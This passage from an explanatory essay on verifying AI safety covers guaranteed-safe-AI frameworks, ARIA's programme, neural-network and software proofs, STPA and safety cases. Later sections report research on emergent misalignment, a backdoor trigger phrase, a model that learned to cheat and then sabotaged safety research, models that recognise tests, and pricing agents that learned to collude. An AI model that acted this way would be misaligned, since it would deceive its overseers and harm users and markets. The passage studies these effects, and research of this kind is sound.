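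The bank could find that side effect only by offering the ordinary interest rate to some randomly chosen borrowers, regardless of their forecasts, and comparing their default rate with that of the other borrowers. Nobody could make this comparison, with and without the intervention, for the elk of Yellowstone, but a bank can make it at little cost because it has thousands of borrowers and can afford a few bad loans.

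This kind of comparison can't detect a change in traffic on the street past the school unless someone counts the cars there. The water tank was easier to monitor because people cared only about its depth. If a shift affects only things that nobody measures, it goes undetected, and a system with a safe fallback gets no signal to switch to it.

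## Verifying AI systems before deployment

Monitoring finds a problem only after a system is in use, and only if someone measures the right thing. Developers would therefore like to show that an AI system is safe before they release it. The most ambitious plan for this is guaranteed safe AI, which Ammann defended against Dickson. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts that such a guarantee needs.

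### World model, specification and verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the world model and the specification and produces evidence, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it, so nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside.

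Suppose an AI system sets the doses for the drug pump. The safety specification might be that the patient never has more than 50 mg of the drug in the blood. The world model would describe how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and the verifier would have to show that, in that model, the system's doses never put the patient over the limit. In the scheme used for the traffic lights, the world model is W and the safety specification is R, because the specification concerns the patient and not just the pump.

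Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. They give six levels for the world model:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested by whether it takes models from the scientific literature seriously |
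| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The safety specification has levels from 0 to 7. At level 1, a panel of people judges the system by intuition. At level 3, someone writes formal rules for a few limited properties, and at level 7 the specification covers everything people might want in any situation. The verifier has levels from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and informal tests come next. At levels 4 and 5, a program searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where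 the verifier shows how much it has left unchecked.

Level 5 for the world model uses no model, so it can't omit anything, but it works only for properties of the machine's own outputs. For example, the 10 mg cap in the last line of the pump's program holds whatever the world is like, but the patient could still exceed 50 mg if a nurse gives a second dose by hand.

A high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier combined with a level 1 world model would give a sound limit on how often the system fails, but only in the simulator.

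### Where an omitted interaction gets in

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every potential effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. They are right, but this makes the guarantee depend on someone's judgement of what is relevant. People who have never thought of a nurse giving a second dose can't judge whether it matters. If they leave it out when they build the model, the verifier can't detect the omission, because it takes the world model as given.

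How likely we are to get a sound and useful world model depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is a system that translates programs from one language to another. Its world model has to cover only what the program may receive as input and what an attacker can do. Another is a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate and proves that they won't harm ecosystems. After ten years of counting, ecologists could not establish how far wolves had reduced a single elk herd, so nobody is close to having such a model for that task.

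Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

As with the water tank, the guarantee weakens over longer periods, and someone has to supply ε. The model contains no information about interactions that nobody has thought of, so evidence about them has to come from a record of past surprises.

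Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for such plans, they argue, it is predictable enough for a good world model. This is only partly convincing, because a planner needs to predict only what affects its own goal, and it can correct its course along the way. The recommendation system could maximise revenue without predicting its effects on users' well-being. A world model for safety has to predict such side effects even when they don't matter to the planner's goal.

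Their last reply, which Ammann also gave, is that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, though the list of assumptions can still be incomplete. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagreed about whether such a permissive model can still be used to prove anything useful.

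### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann now directs it.

The programme began in 2024 with two aims, which Ammann recalls in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The first was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine research teams that started work on such mathematical guarantees.

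ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple said he had expected to choose no winner for the phase meant to train specialised AI systems, because ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities it was to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into software tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continued. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

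*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay about the new direction, announced £20 million for teams that would use AI to verify important software in eight-week sprints. ARIA also invited teams to attack the results, which is sensible because attackers have a reason to look for interactions that the provers left out. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by December 2026 the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

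The programme runs until the end of 2027, and by December 2026 ARIA had reported no finished system with a quantitative guarantee. One team working on the supply of medicines had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and begun testing with companies. This work is progress towards a world model but does not yet provide a guarantee. The move to cybersecurity is reasonable because designers specify exactly how a computer should behave. For the same reason, success there would be weak evidence that the approach can work for an electricity grid or a hospital.

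### What verifiers prove about neural networks

Some guarantees require a proof about a neural network itself. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that the output meets a stated condition for every input within a stated range.

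The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, it requires that

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then x′ gets the same label as x

This rules out errors from tiny changes to one particular image. It doesn't cover a new photograph of the same object, or a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

A network with two units shows how verifiers work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network adds them. Suppose we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so ranges alone show only that the result is at most 2. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the result is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, the first unit outputs 0 and the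 result is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Every unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases at worst. Good verifiers first calculate tight ranges, which often show that most units are always on or always off and so don't need to be split into cases.

Developers of these tools compare them every year at VNN-COMP, the competition for neural-network verification. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh competition for July 2026. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, and the tool α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021.

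The problems used over the years vary greatly in size. One set contains networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 units. A typical property to check is that the network doesn't recommend a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. An image classifier at the other extreme has 138 million weights, and verifiers can check it only for very small changes to an image. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 1,200 times as many.

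Even a verifier that could handle a large language model would need a formal specification of the property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Local robustness is much easier to specify because it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs.

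Another annual competition, which four tools entered in 2026, is for tools that check neural networks together with equations describing the equipment the networks control. These equations are a small world model, so a proof that a network keeps a drone at a safe height applies only to the wind conditions included in the equations.

### Six million lines of proof

The main obstacle to verifying ordinary programs has been the labor of writing proofs. The original proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that AI agents had proved important security properties of the Signal protocol's code in four weeks. This protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

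ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people used AI models to help write the security goals as formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs, which Lean checked. Agents also audited the result and picked out 1% of it for people to examine. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and the agents proved both faulty versions insecure. This is useful evidence that the specifications rule out some real faults, although the test covered only faults that people had already found.

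According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of the proof deal with the protocol's mathematics. Another 5.3 million connect that mathematics to the individual machine instructions. The researchers verified the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't make the proof irrelevant. But this required a model of the processor and the operating system, and the proof depends on that model being accurate.

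Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic components meet their contracts. The trusted lines are only 0.4% of the total, but the record of HACL* shows that a small unverified part can contain most of the bugs that users find. The line count is more reassuring than the percentage, because people can read 26,000 lines, although it takes time. The proof doesn't cover the whole Signal app or every phone, and its theorems would still hold if an intruder kept control of a phone and read messages from its screen.

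Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed what the work cost. The team also had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code, and one of the researchers said they were far from being able to do this for all software. Still, other projects also suggest that proofs are getting much cheaper. In slides published by Lean (2026), an engineer on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, says his team verifies code faster than it can write it.

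These proofs hold only under certain conditions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* says its proofs cover every input that meets the stated preconditions. In the project described in Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, engineers had to rewrite the parts of a Linux driver that their tools couldn't handle, then automatically checked the rewritten version against the original. The company says it trusts nothing that AI generates, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. This is a good policy, although the kernel itself has had faults.

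AI-written proofs make it practical to obtain a low P(X|A), in the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, for much more software, but they don't by themselves reduce the chance that the argument rests on a false assumption. Discussing software companies' plans to verify code with AI, Metz argues in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. Ammann likewise expects people's trust in software to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and her programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

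Proofs that take minutes instead of months can help with part of that audit, because an engineer can remove each assumption in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows. This identifies the assumptions the proof needs, so people know which ones to test in the world. It can't reveal that the conclusion also depends on something missing from the world model.

### Looking for hazards in the lines of control

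Engineers can search systematically for hazards even when nobody can write a proof. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen without any component breaking. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on independently written programs, developed STPA.

An analyst starts by listing the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous if the controller doesn't take it, takes it, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could happen.

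An automatic monitor that can pause an AI agent might fail to do so when the agent is about to delete a customer's files, or might pause it only after the files are gone. The pause might also end before anyone has found the fault. Or the monitor might pause a harmless agent halfway through moving money between two accounts, when the money has left one but not reached the other. This interrupted transfer is a side effect of the safety measure itself, and a developer who looked only for dangerous abilities in the agent could easily miss it.

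*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems. Mylius observed that the companies building these systems had published safety frameworks but had not described in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He found that STPA can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing measures, such as model tests and emergency procedures. He also thinks a fixed method could let language models do more of the analysis.

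STPA has an advantage for unlisted hazards because the analyst derives them from the diagram instead of having to think of each one separately. The work also grows slowly, since 50 control actions produce 200 questions, whereas 50 parts have over a thousand trillion possible subsets. But the diagram can omit an influence, just as a world model can. A tyre does not control a fuel tank, so an analyst who studied only the lines of control on Concorde could have missed how a tyre could rupture a tank. Mylius compares STPA with less structured analysis, so his result doesn't show how many hazards both would miss.

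### Safety cases

Hazard analysis produces a list of problems, and somebody then has to decide whether the system is safe enough despite them. In many industries, developers use a safety case to argue that it is. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in the setting where people will use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

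A safety case can combine proofs, tests and expert judgement. For an AI agent, a developer might argue that it cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The first argument depends on how well people have tested the agent's abilities, the second on how well the safeguards work, and the third on whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

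In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It said they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft maker can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft, but a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. The guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

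OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. But the layers may share a weakness, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. A safety case that relies on them therefore needs evidence that they don't fail together.

People who write a safety case usually organise it around the hazards they have identified, and they may stop looking for others once the argument seems complete. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case should have identified the danger, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown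 for so long.

A barrier that limits harm whatever its cause can protect people from hazards that are missing from the list. An isolated test environment is supposed to be such a barrier for AI systems in training. But Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that several of these environments proved less isolated in 2026 than developers had assumed. Isolation was therefore a false environment assumption. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, and now monitors its most advanced models in most of the settings where people use them.

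### An unforeseen effect of training

Training a model is also an intervention, and it can have side effects. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported one in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the role of AI.

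The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, here meaning that they expressed harmful aims or views. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they produced interesting results, so the rate is probably higher than for typical questions. On a larger set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% for some models.

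When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model gave almost no misaligned answers, even though the assistant's code was the same. So insecure code alone does not produce the effect. The model apparently learned something more general from examples in which the assistant seemed to deceive its user.

Few people seem to have expected this. Before publishing, the researchers showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. The survey probably overstates how well anyone could have foreseen the effect, because rating a result is easier than predicting it unprompted. The survey was small and informal, but it is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many will feel they knew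 all along.

A developer has every weight in the network and the exact rule by which training changes it, so the effect followed from a complete description of the parts. As far as anyone knew, though, the only way to find it was to run the training and ask the trained model the right questions, much as Bedau had to run the Game of Life. A developer who tested only the model's programming would have seen exactly the insecure code it was trained to write.

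Researchers have since learned enough to anticipate related effects. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that resembles a "toxic persona", and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to sabotage safety research. The sabotage largely disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. These findings let developers look for a known kind of side effect, but they came after the first case had surprised researchers.

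### Tests that a model can recognise

In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to other questions about 50% of the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have concluded that the model was safe.

The difference between a test and real use can be such a trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested. This makes the distributional shift between testing and use harder to correct, because the model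 responds to it. More tests of the same kind would not help, even if there were enough to detect very rare failures.

The gap existed before models could recognise tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The testers had to guess what millions of people would try. For the newer problem, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises a test and stop the process if the rate reaches a set level. This check is useful if people can observe signs that the model has recognised a test.

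### Agents that affect one another

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use many AI agents that interact. Economists have found clear examples of effects that appear only when several agents interact. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated sellers that used simple learning programs to set prices. Each program was designed to maximise its own profit and could communicate with the others only through prices.

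The researchers measured the outcome by

Δ = (π − πᶜ) / (πᵐ − πᶜ)

where π is the average profit, πᶜ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᵐ is the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If competition would give each seller £100 and a monopoly £200, the programs earned between £170 and £190.

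To find out why the programs' prices were high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher prices. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had told them to. This took many thousands of rounds of learning, which would be impractical for real sellers. But later experiments by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language-model agents also reached high prices, and much faster. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

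Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, but it supports the same conclusion. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose when both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.
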